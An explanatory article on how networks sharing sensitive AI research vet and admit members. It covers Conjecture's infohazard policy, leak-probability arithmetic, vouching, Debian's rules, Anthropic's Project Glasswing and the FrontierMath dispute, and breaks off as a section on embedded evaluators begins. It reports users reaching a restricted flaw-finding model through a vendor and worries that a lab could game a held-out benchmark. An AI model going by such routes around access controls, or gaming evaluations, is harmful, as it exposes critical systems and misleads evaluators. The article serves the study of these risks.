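# How trust networks for sharing sensitive AI research choose, check and remove their members

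## What sensitive AI research is and what vetting must find out

Sensitive AI research is work on artificial intelligence that could speed up dangerous capabilities or help someone do harm if it were widely released. It may be a finding, a method or a finished system. The people who produce it often share it with only a selected few. A trust network is a set of people or organizations that share work this way. Some networks have membership lists and signed agreements, while others are a handful of researchers who know one another and talk freely. In both kinds, vetting is any check made before deciding whether to admit someone, from asking a mutual friend about them to a government investigation.

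The practice rests on the idea of an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information that can cause harm by spreading. AI researchers usually shorten it to "infohazard", which has come to have two meanings. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the London AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes information that hurts the person who hears it from information that makes mass destruction more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong people. Trust networks in AI exist because of the second kind. Learning a hazardous training method doesn't harm the researcher, but it can endanger third parties, who have no say in who hears about it.

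Suppose a team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, wants to trace a model's unwanted behavior to the training data that caused it. Along the way, the team finds a method for telling which training examples the model learns from. The same method lets anyone drop the useless examples and train an equally able model with half the computing power. Publishing it would help other alignment researchers, but it would also help every company racing to build stronger systems, including those that take few precautions.

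Another example is a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A maintainer can use its output to repair a program, and an intruder can use the same output to break in. The outcome depends on who has the model and who finds the flaws first. The AI company Anthropic restricted the release of one such model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Sharing a training method puts different demands on a gatekeeper than giving access to a model. A training method may fit in a sentence, and nobody can make a person forget it. A model can stay on its owner's servers, where the owner can log what each user does and close accounts, so the owner can withdraw access unless somebody has copied the model.

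### Why people share with a few

A researcher with a result like this could publish it or tell nobody. Publication brings criticism, corrections and follow-up work, but nobody can undo it. Telling nobody avoids that risk but wastes most of the result's value. If the owner of a flaw-finding model says nothing, the flaws stay open for the next person who finds them. The loss is less visible in research. Conjecture argued that almost no ideas are solutions in themselves, and that their value lies in what other people do with them. Sharing also lets colleagues notice when two teams are doing the same work or when one team's work is useless.

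Another reason to start with a small group is that, as Conjecture noted, it is usually unclear in advance which hazards would do serious damage if they got out. Researchers can always share a paper more widely later, or publish it, but they can't take it back from people who have read it. Some organizations disclose even less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has studied AI risk since the early 2000s, announced in 2018 that it would keep new research undisclosed by default.

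When outsiders notice that research is being withheld, the secrecy can draw attention to it. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers this problem, known as the Streisand effect. People find censorship interesting whatever is being censored, may take offence at it, and reasonably infer that the hidden information is worth knowing. An organization that routinely withholds information might weaken the effect, because any single refusal would then reveal little, but according to the digest this could also backfire. Conjecture's policy was that staff should avoid hinting that hazardous projects existed, but should openly admit, if asked, that they had a policy of hiding some things.

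### A worked design: Conjecture's policy

Few trust networks publish their rules, but Conjecture did in July 2022. The document shows what a network must decide once it stops relying on its members' good sense.

Conjecture's policy covered only information that might hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It did not cover facts that would merely embarrass the company. Its examples include code, techniques and theories that make neural networks train faster. Employees were also not to reveal that the company used a speed-up technique from the published literature, or even that it was interested in using one. The worry was that a leak would draw attention to the technique. Most of the many techniques in the literature lead nowhere, so it is useful to know which one a serious laboratory has picked out, even when the technique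 itself is public.

Conjecture gave each project one of three labels. "Secret" meant that only specific, listed individuals could know about it. "Private" meant that a looser group could know, such as the whole company or another alignment organization, and Conjecture told staff to use this label sparingly because its edges were vague. "Public" meant that anyone could know. Where possible, the labels applied to whole projects or code repositories rather than single ideas. This hid more than necessary but left people with fewer secrets to keep track of. Any new project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities began as secret. Any employee could ask for that label, and management had to justify a refusal.

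Every secret or private project at Conjecture had an access document, a written list of who knew about the project and which details they could mention more widely. Conjecture acknowledged that the list was a small security risk but kept it because people cannot coordinate if they do not know whom they may talk to. When a private project became secret, a separate list recorded the people who would no longer work on it but still knew about it.

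An "infohazard coordinator" could see all the projects, settled doubtful cases and kept track of what Conjecture was and was not working on. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, held this role, and three colleagues, listed by first name, were next in line for it. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a standalone copy of the rules, gives the same line of succession by job title.

A member who wanted to add someone to a secret project first talked to the project leader, then told everyone already on the list. If anyone objected, the coordinator made the final decision. If nobody objected, the coordinator could still refuse, but only because of private information about the newcomer. Loosening a project's label was harder. A secret project could become private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and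 a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Any one member could therefore block a release, so each person added to a secret project made it harder to declassify.

All of this settles who decides but gives almost no guidance on how to judge the candidate. The closest thing to a test is Conjecture's advice on audiences, which urged extra caution around engineers who work on capabilities, executives, public figures, and people who had let hazardous information slip before or did not take the subject seriously. Conjecture also preferred not to employ people who have trouble keeping secrets, but admitted that applicants are poor judges of their own ability to keep them.

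The design relied heavily on Leahy, the coordinator. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret would be dismissed, including senior leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the others who knew the secret could see his reasons. If he came under suspicion himself, the next in line would judge. This deals with a coordinator who is accused, but it does less about one who is mistaken, because employees who could see only their own projects were badly placed to notice if the company's work as a whole was adding to the danger.

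Conjecture could not threaten people at other organizations with dismissal, so it relied on the threat of a ruined reputation, which it thought would be enough while the field stayed small. It hoped that others would adopt similar rules, so that researchers from two organizations could talk without first negotiating terms. A private research system for alignment researchers to share was also proposed that year. By November 2022, according to Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, the policy bound all its employees and plenty of people had praised it, but no other organization had publicly committed to anything like it, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. Outsiders cannot tell how many secrets the policy kept, because its successes are hidden and its failures often are too.

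### Four things that vetting must establish

To call someone "trustworthy" is to make at least four separate claims, and people routinely check one and assume the rest.

The first claim is that the person means well and wants to prevent the harm that the network worries about, rather than profit from the material. Most people have this in mind when they ask a friend whether a newcomer is all right. But a decent person who sincerely believes that the public has a right to know about a dangerous method may still leak it on principle.

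Discretion is the habit of not talking. In one of Conjecture's practice scenarios, somebody at an informal gathering brings up a clever idea close to an employee's secret project. The employee would love to compare notes and may never meet this person again. Conjecture recommends listening, saying nothing about the project, and going through the slow admission process if it seems worth it. It also advises against telling romantic partners. An employee may be right that a partner is safe to tell, but if everyone reasons that way, each member of the project is relying on the other members' partners, whom they have had no chance to assess.

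Vetting must also assess a candidate's judgment about what is dangerous, because a discreet person guards only what they recognize as a secret. Someone who would never mention an unpublished method might still tell a conference audience which published method their team has been trying, which is the last kind of leak on Conjecture's list. Experts disagree about what to keep secret. Some alignment researchers think nearly any insight about AI should stay among trusted people. Others reply that ideas are easy to come by, that few of them help anyone build stronger systems, and that fear of speaking does more damage to safety work than the leaks would. Two members of the same network can hold these opposing views in good faith, and they will leak at very different rates.

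Finally, vetting must find out how well a person can resist pressure and protect the material from theft. Pressure can mean money, threats, an order from an employer, or the strain of having nobody to talk to. Theft doesn't need the member's cooperation. A well-meaning, discreet person with excellent judgment may still keep the material on a laptop that a competent intruder can open. Conjecture deliberately left this out of its policy, which was meant to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and put off defence against spies to later rules. That was reasonable for a small start-up in 2022, but spies are a current concern for the larger companies. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested.

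Evidence that a person has one of these qualities is often not evidence that they have another. Someone who has been their friend for ten years may know their motives well but not know how well they protect their passwords. A strong publication record suggests technical judgment, but it may also reflect a liking for publishing, which could make it harder for the person to keep research private.

### Two ways to be wrong

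A gatekeeper can make a false admission, letting in someone who will leak or misuse the material, or a false exclusion, keeping out someone who would have been trustworthy and useful. The gatekeeper can't observe a person's future conduct and has to judge from signs such as references, past behaviour and interview answers. Some trustworthy people look worse on these signs than some untrustworthy ones, so any standard the gatekeeper sets will lead to some errors.

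In an invented example, 1,000 people want access and 20 of them would leak. A lenient bar stops half of those 20 and turns away 5% of the 980 sound candidates, which gives 10 false admissions and 49 false exclusions. A strict bar, using the same evidence, stops 18 of the 20 but turns away 30% of the sound candidates, which gives 2 false admissions and 294 false exclusions. The strict bar prevents eight more bad admissions but excludes 245 more sound candidates, or about 31 for each additional leaker stopped. It is the better choice only if admitting one leaker does more damage than losing 31 useful colleagues. That may well be true for a method that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but it probably isn't for a modest training speed-up that a rival will rediscover within months.

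Without better evidence, a gatekeeper can reduce one of the two errors only by increasing the other. Better evidence can reduce both, which is the main reason to spend money on vetting.

Gatekeepers learn about their wrong admissions more often than their wrong exclusions. A leak sometimes comes to light, and people remember who let the leaker in. But when a network excludes someone who would have spotted a flaw in an experiment, nobody finds out. Networks therefore probably drift towards excluding too many people, and rules that let a single objection hold up an admission add to this.

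### Does trust scale?

Conjecture justified its whole system by claiming that "trust does not scale", and supported the claim with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90%, to 4%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the entire company would get out.

The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Let *p* be the chance that one person leaks in a given year. That person keeps quiet with probability 1−*p*. If the *n* people in the group behave independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is

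1 − (1−*p*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 10 people | 30 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The risk of a leak grows with time just as it grows with the number of people. Ten people who hold a secret for ten years run the same 63% risk of a leak as a hundred people who hold it for one year.

So the direction of the claim is right, but its strength depends entirely on *p*. Conjecture's percentages were illustrations, not based on data, and had no stated time period. On the most favourable of the three, a secret known to all 30 people has about a three-in-four chance of staying secret. If the true yearly figure were 0.1%, a company of that size could share nearly everything internally for years.

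The formula also requires independence, meaning that one person's leaking doesn't change the chance that another will. This is rarely true of colleagues. Conjecture thought a leak was more likely if, among other things, a project ran for a long time, was frightening, or was dangerous in a way that wasn't obvious. These factors affect everyone on the project, as do morale, leadership and a badly guarded server.

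When people's risks rise and fall together, leaks cluster, and the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average *p*. Suppose an outsider thinks a group of 100 people is equally likely to be careful, with a yearly risk of 0.1% per person, or careless, with 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one leak drops from 63% to about 47%. In the extreme case, where a single shared cause makes either everybody or nobody leak, it is 1%. But a shared weakness usually raises everyone's risk above what it would otherwise have been, and when it does cause leaks, a great deal comes out at once.

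Group size can also change *p*. A leaker in a group of five can expect the other four to work out who did it, but in a group of five hundred that fear mostly disappears, and people may stop thinking of the material as secret. If *p* was measured in small groups, the formula would therefore understate the danger in large ones.

A network can reduce the risk by showing each secret to fewer people, under the need-to-know rule that Conjecture borrowed from classified work, or by choosing people better, which lowers *p*. In the table, a hundred people at 0.1% carry the same risk as ten people at 1%, so vetting that cut the leak rate tenfold would let a network grow tenfold without raising its risk. But that calculation treats everyone as equally reliable. If one person with a yearly risk of 20% joins 99 people whose risk is 0.1% each, the chance of a leak is 28%, compared with 10% for a hundred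 people at 0.1%. A thief or recruiter who can tell which person is the least reliable will target that person rather than the other 99.

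## Personal acquaintance and vouching

The easiest way for a network to choose people well is to ask somebody who already knows them. In alignment research this often happens around a shared document. A researcher writes up a result and sends the link to three colleagues they have confided in before. One of the three suggests sharing the draft with a former officemate who has worked on the same problem. The researcher has never met the officemate, so they ask the colleague whether he can be trusted with sensitive drafts, hear that he can, and add his address. A week later the officemate suggests adding somebody else.

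After a few rounds the author depends on the discretion of people they have never spoken to. Usually nobody keeps a list like Conjecture's access document, so a reader who wants to discuss the draft has to guess who else has seen it. The author's question was also vague, so the colleague may have meant that the officemate is clever, or good company, without ever having seen him keep a secret.

Personal acquaintance is still a valuable way to judge whether someone can be trusted. A longtime colleague has seen how a candidate reacts to losing arguments and missing out on credit, and knows whether they keep confidences. A person who shares one colleague's secrets will probably share another's. A stranger sees only the candidate's published work and what the candidate chooses to say about it. Building a record with colleagues also takes time, which deters most people with bad intentions, though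 it did not deter the contributor who spent years earning trust before planting a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils.

Even close friends can remember a person's indiscretions but not count the secrets the person kept, because they never learned there was anything to tell. They also don't know how the person would respond to an offer that nobody has made yet. And friends want to be kind, so they give generous references.

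### A proposal to replace the shared document

In September 2022 porby, a user of the forum LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, tried to design a better way to share research privately than informal networks. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, porby wrote that these networks serve the purpose to some degree but are difficult to scale up safely, and described three hypothetical people whom they fail.

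One independent researcher stumbles on a trick that makes models learn much faster. A small model trained on a home workstation now predicts text better than one of OpenAI's well-known models of the time. The trick also does well on tests of helpfulness and honesty, so safety researchers should hear about it, but the researcher has no close working relationships in the field, and telling the wrong person could be disastrous. Another researcher wants to start a project that touches on an obscure, already published method for improving models. Asking publicly whether anyone has already done the work would draw attention to the method. A third researcher works at a large technology company that has found something useful for alignment. The company won't pursue the finding because it doesn't improve capabilities, and won't release it because doing so might reveal future products. The employee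 lobbies for a while, then gives up.

porby's answer was a central system, independent of any one organization, that would make it easy to submit material and hard to read it. Anyone could send in a question, a paper or a dataset. Reading would need explicit approval, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive items. Permissions couldn't form a simple ladder, because a company might accept readers from a university but not from a competitor. Contracts would back up the technical protections. Since most contributors could not search the archive, some of the approved readers would have to monitor what came in and tell people when their work overlapped. porby thought the system could ignore threats such as the kidnapping of a reader, because a rival could much more easily hire somebody senior for a lot of money.

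porby then asked about a dozen people, who thought the system might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them was having. porby came to expect that staff at large organizations would submit only what they would also publish openly. Nobody was enthusiastic about coordinating between people with different levels of access. The alternative was to pay highly trusted, well-informed people to do this work instead of research, which porby found questionable. porby concluded that the gap was real but that this proposal did not fill it well.

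A dozen conversations are weak evidence, and one commenter objected that a problem shared by the whole field may not show up as a problem for any individual. The commenter preferred a single private space where members could talk without fine-grained permissions. That would remove most of the coordinators' work, but it would also make admission decisions more important, because every member could read everything.

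Only people with established contacts could have run porby's system, and they had the least to gain from it. One commenter under the proposal who did need it was a few days into research and wanted feedback to avoid wasting time on useless ideas. The newcomer was willing to keep a running log for a mentor to read but did not know whom to invite, since the log would contain potentially harmful ideas. porby suggested asking in public about anything safe or already well known, joining a training program, talking to a grantmaker, and sending polite messages to researchers. porby had no good answer for the dangerous material and mentioned having dropped a few lines of research for that reason.

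A newcomer without contacts has to vet other researchers and be vetted by them. They can't tell which well-known researchers are discreet, and they can't show their most impressive result to get attention, because that result is sensitive. They can build relationships through harmless work, but that takes months, and they may need to share a discovery sooner.

### What a voucher's word is worth

Suppose an author trusts a colleague's judgment of people, the colleague trusts an officemate's, and the officemate recommends a reader. If each of these three judgments is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With seven judgments, it falls below half. A poor judge of character may still recommend a reliable person by luck. If half of all unknown readers are reliable, the reader at the end of the three-judgment chain is reliable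 about 86% of the time (0.73 plus half of the remaining 0.27), but the author can't tell whether a particular recommendation was right only by luck.

Details also disappear as a recommendation passes from person to person. The first voucher may say "very sharp, a bit talkative after a few drinks", and by the third telling only "very sharp" is left. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, the sociologist Ronald Burt (2000) cites research on a securities exchange to support the general point that information gets worse as it moves through intermediaries, and uses it to explain the value of direct connections.

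Designers of encryption software had to turn such intuitions into rules. Anyone can publish an encryption key under any name, so users of PGP, a program for private email, sign one another's keys to certify who owns them. These signatures form the "web of trust". GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, accepts a key if it has been signed by one person the user fully trusts or three the user partially trusts. According to GnuPG's own wiki, most people don't want to maintain these trust ratings, and without them the program can verify only the keys that the user has signed personally. According to the Nakamoto Institute's *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, PGP allowed chains of no more than two links, and longer ones would have required some way to judge signatures by people the user did not know.

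Adding a second voucher helps more than shortening the chain, provided the two vouchers formed their opinions separately. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 candidates would leak, and that each voucher approves 90% of the sound candidates and 10% of the leakers.

| Rule for admission | Leakers admitted, of 20 | Sound candidates refused, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One voucher approves | 2 | 98 |
| Two independent vouchers both approve | 0.2 | 186 |
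| Two both approve, but half the time the second copies the first | 1.1 | 142 |
| Either of two independent vouchers approves | 3.8 | 10 |

Requiring two independent approvals cuts the expected number of leakers admitted to a tenth and nearly doubles the number of good people refused. If the second voucher often copies the first, most of the reduction in leakers is lost, but much of the increase in refusals remains. The last row is closest to how informal sharing works, because a candidate whom one member turns down can ask another. A leaker who asked ten such vouchers would have a 65% chance of being approved by at least one.

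Even counting the people who vouch for someone is difficult in software. In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) suggested requiring a set number of signatures, so that an impostor would have to deceive that many people. The developer Daniel Kahn Gillmor pointed out that one person can hold many keys. Human referees rarely have false identities, but if three of them are repeating what the candidate's supervisor told them, they amount to one referee.

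People would vouch more carefully if they stood to lose something by a mistake, as they often do in business. *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012), a draft chapter by Burt, draws on a study of agents who introduced investors to about a thousand venture funds. Agents of higher standing had better access to the most prestigious funds, and the study's author inferred that a record of representing good clients was an asset an agent could lose.

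Someone who vouches for a reader of a secret draft has less to fear. If one reader in 50 leaks and one leak in ten is traced, the voucher faces embarrassment once in 500 recommendations, whereas refusing a friend is awkward every time. A network could raise the stakes by recording who recommended whom, but if it raises them too far, members will vouch only for people like themselves. Nobody knows much about how vouchers make this tradeoff. *Reputation on the Line* (2025), a study of high-risk work, notes that there is little research on what motivates third parties to share what they know.

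### Debian's written rules

The fullest written rules for vouching come from Debian, a volunteer project with roughly a thousand members that produces a free operating system. A full developer can upload software without supervision, so admitting one bad member could put harmful code on many machines. Members live all over the world and rarely meet, and Debian's *Step 2*, a guide to checking identity, concludes that they can't build trust through personal contact alone.

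Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* explains that applicants start by submitting corrections and preparing software packages, which an existing developer, called a sponsor, checks and uploads. After a while, they need signatures on their encryption key and an advocate, a developer who has worked with them in recent months. An application manager then takes them through the remaining checks of identity, intentions and technical skill.

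A key signature certifies only that the key belongs to the person who claims it. Debian's *Keysigning* tells members never to sign for someone they have not met, even if a friend brings that person's identity card, because the signature would add nothing to the friend's word. Advocates vouch for more than identity. In the model statement in Debian's *Tips for writing advocacy messages*, the advocate declares that they have personally worked with the applicant long enough to know they are fit for full, unsupervised access now. Members must not advocate for someone they only expect to become useful. Advocates sign the statement and put their reputation behind it. An applicant active in two projects should find an advocate in each, rather than ask one person to research work they didn't see.

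All this is much more exact than "he's all right with this sort of thing". In practice Debian requires only one advocate, fewer than the advice suggests. Debian's *Advocate* (2021) records an application supported by a single developer, who had worked with the applicant professionally and had reviewed his uploads for the past year. Within the same minute, the website posted a note that a second advocate would be desirable and approved the requirement.

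Even a clear rule can become a formality. In *What defines an identity?* (2014), the Debian developer Gunnar Wolf describes a 2005 party in Finland where more than 200 people lined up to check one another's passports so they could sign keys. It took about two hours, and by the end nobody was really checking and everyone trusted somebody else to object. The next year, in Mexico, a member named Martin Krafft tested this by presenting an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which isn't a country. Dozens of people agreed to sign his key before one objected loudly.

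The test was imperfect because many of those who agreed, Wolf among them, had known Krafft for years and didn't need his card. Krafft reported that only one person in ten had refused, but in the mailing-list thread *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys* (2006) Javier Fernández-Sanguino Peña replied that he had privately noted which keys he would not sign and had told nobody at the party. Another member had done the same. They protected their own signatures, but by staying silent they gave the people next in line no warning. Debian later changed the party format so that people talked more and fewer pairs signed each other's keys.

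Debian also has to deal with newcomers who know nobody. Debian's *Key consistency checks* (2026) describes an applicant for a junior status who had no signatures in July 2026. The reviewer thanked them for their contributions and asked how they planned to get either one signature or the two strong endorsements that Debian accepts instead. Endorsements work as a substitute because the applicant's contributions are public and any member can inspect them. A researcher with a dangerous result has to hide the best evidence of their ability, and Debian's process doesn't test whether a person can keep a secret.

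### Does gossip add information?

A member who has doubts about a candidate will usually ask mutual acquaintances. A close group should know its people well if they share independent observations when they gossip, but if they mostly repeat what their listeners already think, the group will only become more confident in its existing opinions.

Burt and Marc Knez tested this in 1995 with network data on a probability sample of senior managers in varied jobs. Managers trusted the people they were close to. Mutual contacts raised trust further where the relationship was already strong, but lowered it where the relationship was weak. Gossip seemed to make people more certain of the trust or distrust they already leaned towards. Burt's 2000 review reported that dense networks are as strongly linked to distrust and character assassination as to trust. McEvily, Zaheer and Soda wrote in *Network Trust*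 that they knew of only a handful of empirical studies of networks and trust, including Burt and Knez's.

*Trust Beyond the Network* (Burt, 2022) covers about 46,000 working relationships among bankers and analysts over four years. The more contacts two colleagues shared in one year, the more likely one was to rate the other as good or outstanding the next year. Among 1,233 relationships that had already lasted two years, however, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In a survey of 700 Chinese entrepreneurs about 4,464 relationships, trust, rated on a five-point scale, also rose with the number of mutual contacts.

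The result for older relationships suggests that people rely on third parties mainly until they have experience of their own. A laboratory experiment is consistent with this. Barrera and Buskens (2008), in *Third-Party Effects*, tested several ways people might use information about a partner and found that they learned particularly from their own past dealings. Gossip therefore probably matters most at admission, when the gatekeeper has no direct experience to check it against.

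None of the survey findings shows that the trusted people deserved that trust. The managers, bankers and entrepreneurs reported their opinions of one another, and a group can agree on a wrong opinion. Burt calls this problem "ignorant certainty". *Bandwidth and Echo*, a blog summary of one of Burt's papers, explains that people choose what to disclose in casual conversation. Someone who senses that a colleague likes the candidate will tell the flattering story and leave out the unflattering one. The colleague then counts the story as confirmation.

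Close groups may still have an advantage. Aral and Van Alstyne (2007), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Tradeoff*, argue that as a person's contacts become more diverse, the person gets less information from each one. An outside referee may be independent but know little about the applicant, while a close colleague knows a lot that the rest of the group has already heard. Debian's request for advocates from separate projects is a sensible compromise, because each advocate has worked closely with the applicant and they are less likely to have discussed the applicant with each other.

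Gossip also gives the candidate no chance to reply. Xia, Teoh and colleagues found that people use their knowledge of a network to spread gossip widely without its target finding out (*Knowledge of information cascades through social networks facilitates strategic gossip*, 2025). A researcher who loses access to drafts because of a false rumor may never learn of the rumor.

Close groups may also treat strangers worse. In a study that Burt presents, Chinese chief executives played a game for money against an executive they didn't know. If both cooperated, each received 250 yuan. If only one did, the cooperator received 50 and the other 400, and if neither did, each received 100. Executives whose own contacts were closely connected to one another cooperated less often, especially if their businesses were doing well. Among the successful executives, the pattern was clear only when the researchers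 counted contacts from years earlier as well as current ones, so it may reflect long-standing habits. A single anonymous game is a harsher setting for trust than an email from a named newcomer, who can answer questions.

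## Institutional affiliation

When an unknown researcher asks to see a sensitive draft, the author usually looks at the researcher's email address. If the researcher works for a well-known laboratory, the author may treat the employer's name as a reference and send the draft without asking anyone about the researcher.

There is a reasonable argument for relying on a person's employer. The employer has already screened its staff through interviews, references and sometimes a background check that an informal network couldn't afford. It can dismiss or sue an employee who leaks. It also has a reputation, customers and money to lose, so it has reason to screen and supervise well. Relying on the employer means assessing one institution instead of each of its employees, which saves a great deal of work. A company that wants thousands of people to use a restricted model within weeks has few other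 options.

But employers mostly screen for the ability to do the job. A software company interviews engineers to learn how well they write code, and a criminal record check won't show whether they can keep information confidential.

The threat of dismissal deters people who want to keep their jobs and expect to get caught, but it does little to stop someone with a better offer from a rival. It also serves the employer's interests, which may differ from the network's. An employee who wants to warn outsiders about a danger faces the same threat as one who wants to sell a secret.

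Companies guard their own secrets because a leak would reduce their sales, but a leak of another organization's secret would mostly embarrass them, and only if someone traced it to them. An AI company may also want to use the secret if it is a faster way to train models.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws, it gave access to institutions. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement Anthropic published on April 7, named eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, which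 it did not name in the announcement. The partners were to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source programs, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage.

Anthropic chose the partners because a very large share of the world's exposed software runs on their systems. It expected other developers, including some less committed to safety, to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to start repairing code before then.

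On June 2 Anthropic announced a second round of partners. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and about 150 more organizations would join, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Many of them supply software that other organizations and governments depend on. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the second round brought the program to roughly 200 organizations, including the US government.

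All these grounds concern how badly an organization needs the model, not whether its staff would handle it safely. An organization with poorly protected systems has a stronger need for a flaw-finding tool, but the tool is also easier to steal from it. Anthropic addressed this by making each of the new organizations meet its security requirements before getting access. The June announcement did not specify those requirements, and the April announcement mentioned none, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic checked and how much it relied on the organizations' reputations.

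The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that the partners were useful, but they don't show whether any partner leaked information, which a gatekeeper also wants to know. Good conduct did not guarantee continued access either. A US directive in June cut off the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while Cisco kept its preview.

### Suppliers and contractors

People outside the program reportedly began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks before Bloomberg broke the story. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of that story, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), a handful of people in a private chat group got in partly because one of them worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group had used the model regularly since the announcement, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it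 was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company had no evidence that the access had reached its own core systems or gone beyond that vendor.

Neither account blames any of the organizations that Anthropic selected. The weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so choosing partners more carefully would not have fixed it.

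Each reason to trust an employer is weaker when the person works for a supplier. Anthropic had not hired the contractor, so it depended on somebody else's screening. It could end a contract but could not discipline the person directly. The vendor also had less reputation at stake, since headlines named Anthropic and neither account names the vendor. The group said it was acting out of curiosity, so the damage may have been small, but a criminal group with a contact in the same position might have got in the same way.

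A model's owner can cut off an intruder only after someone notices the intrusion. This group reportedly kept its access for two weeks and was discovered only after it showed the model to a journalist.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but a hobby group getting access with an insider's help is weak evidence for that.

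The point about numbers is stronger. If 50 organizations each let 100 people use the model, the gatekeeper is trusting 5,000 people. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking or misusing it, the formula from the first section gives a 99% chance of at least one incident within the year. At 0.01%, a tenth of the lowest rate considered in that section, the chance is still 39%, and it rises to 86% with 200 such organizations. These rates are invented, and colleagues' risks are not independent. Still, 50 respected organizations look like a much smaller and safer group than the people behind them, who also include the staff of every supplier that can reach the systems.

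### A sponsor the contributors didn't know about

An institution's name can also mislead when none of its staff leak secrets. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The problems had to stay unpublished because a model trained on the answers would score well without being able to do the mathematics. Epoch had the mathematicians who wrote the problems sign confidentiality agreements, and told them not to email the problems or put them into common online editors.

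In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The next month a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many people who worked on the problems had not known who was paying for them. Fortune (2025) and other outlets covered the story. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that, according to the post, more than 60 mathematicians had been unaware of OpenAI's role, and most had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

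Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model on the set and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, and also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked to reveal it before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got an answer only shortly before the o3 launch. Even then, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support without mentioning who owned the problems or could read them.

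OpenAI itself said less publicly. Its employees had described FrontierMath as a "strongly held out" test, meaning one kept out of training. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, cited this description in a reply under the LessWrong post and added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

Epoch's two explanations don't quite match. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them that a laboratory was paying, without naming it. So OpenAI's terms explain why the public didn't know, but Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying.

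There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Several commenters worried instead that a company with a good test could run it as often as it liked on small experimental models and keep the designs that did best, which would speed up its progress without training on the problems. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it.

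Personal acquaintance gave no protection in this case. A commenter who had known Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, for about ten years was confident that he meant well. Someone replied that good intentions only change how long a person takes to give in to incentives. Both may have been right about Sevilla, but neither could have learned the terms of a confidential contract he had signed just by knowing him.

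Anyone who trusts an institution with sensitive work needs to know who funds the institution and who else will receive the material, but a contract may forbid it from saying. One commenter proposed asking Epoch whether it had undisclosed funders and accepting "can't reply" as an answer, which would at least warn the person asking. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part.

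### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

A company that admits outside safety evaluators wants people who won't leak, but the public wants those evaluators to report what they find even if the company dislikes it.

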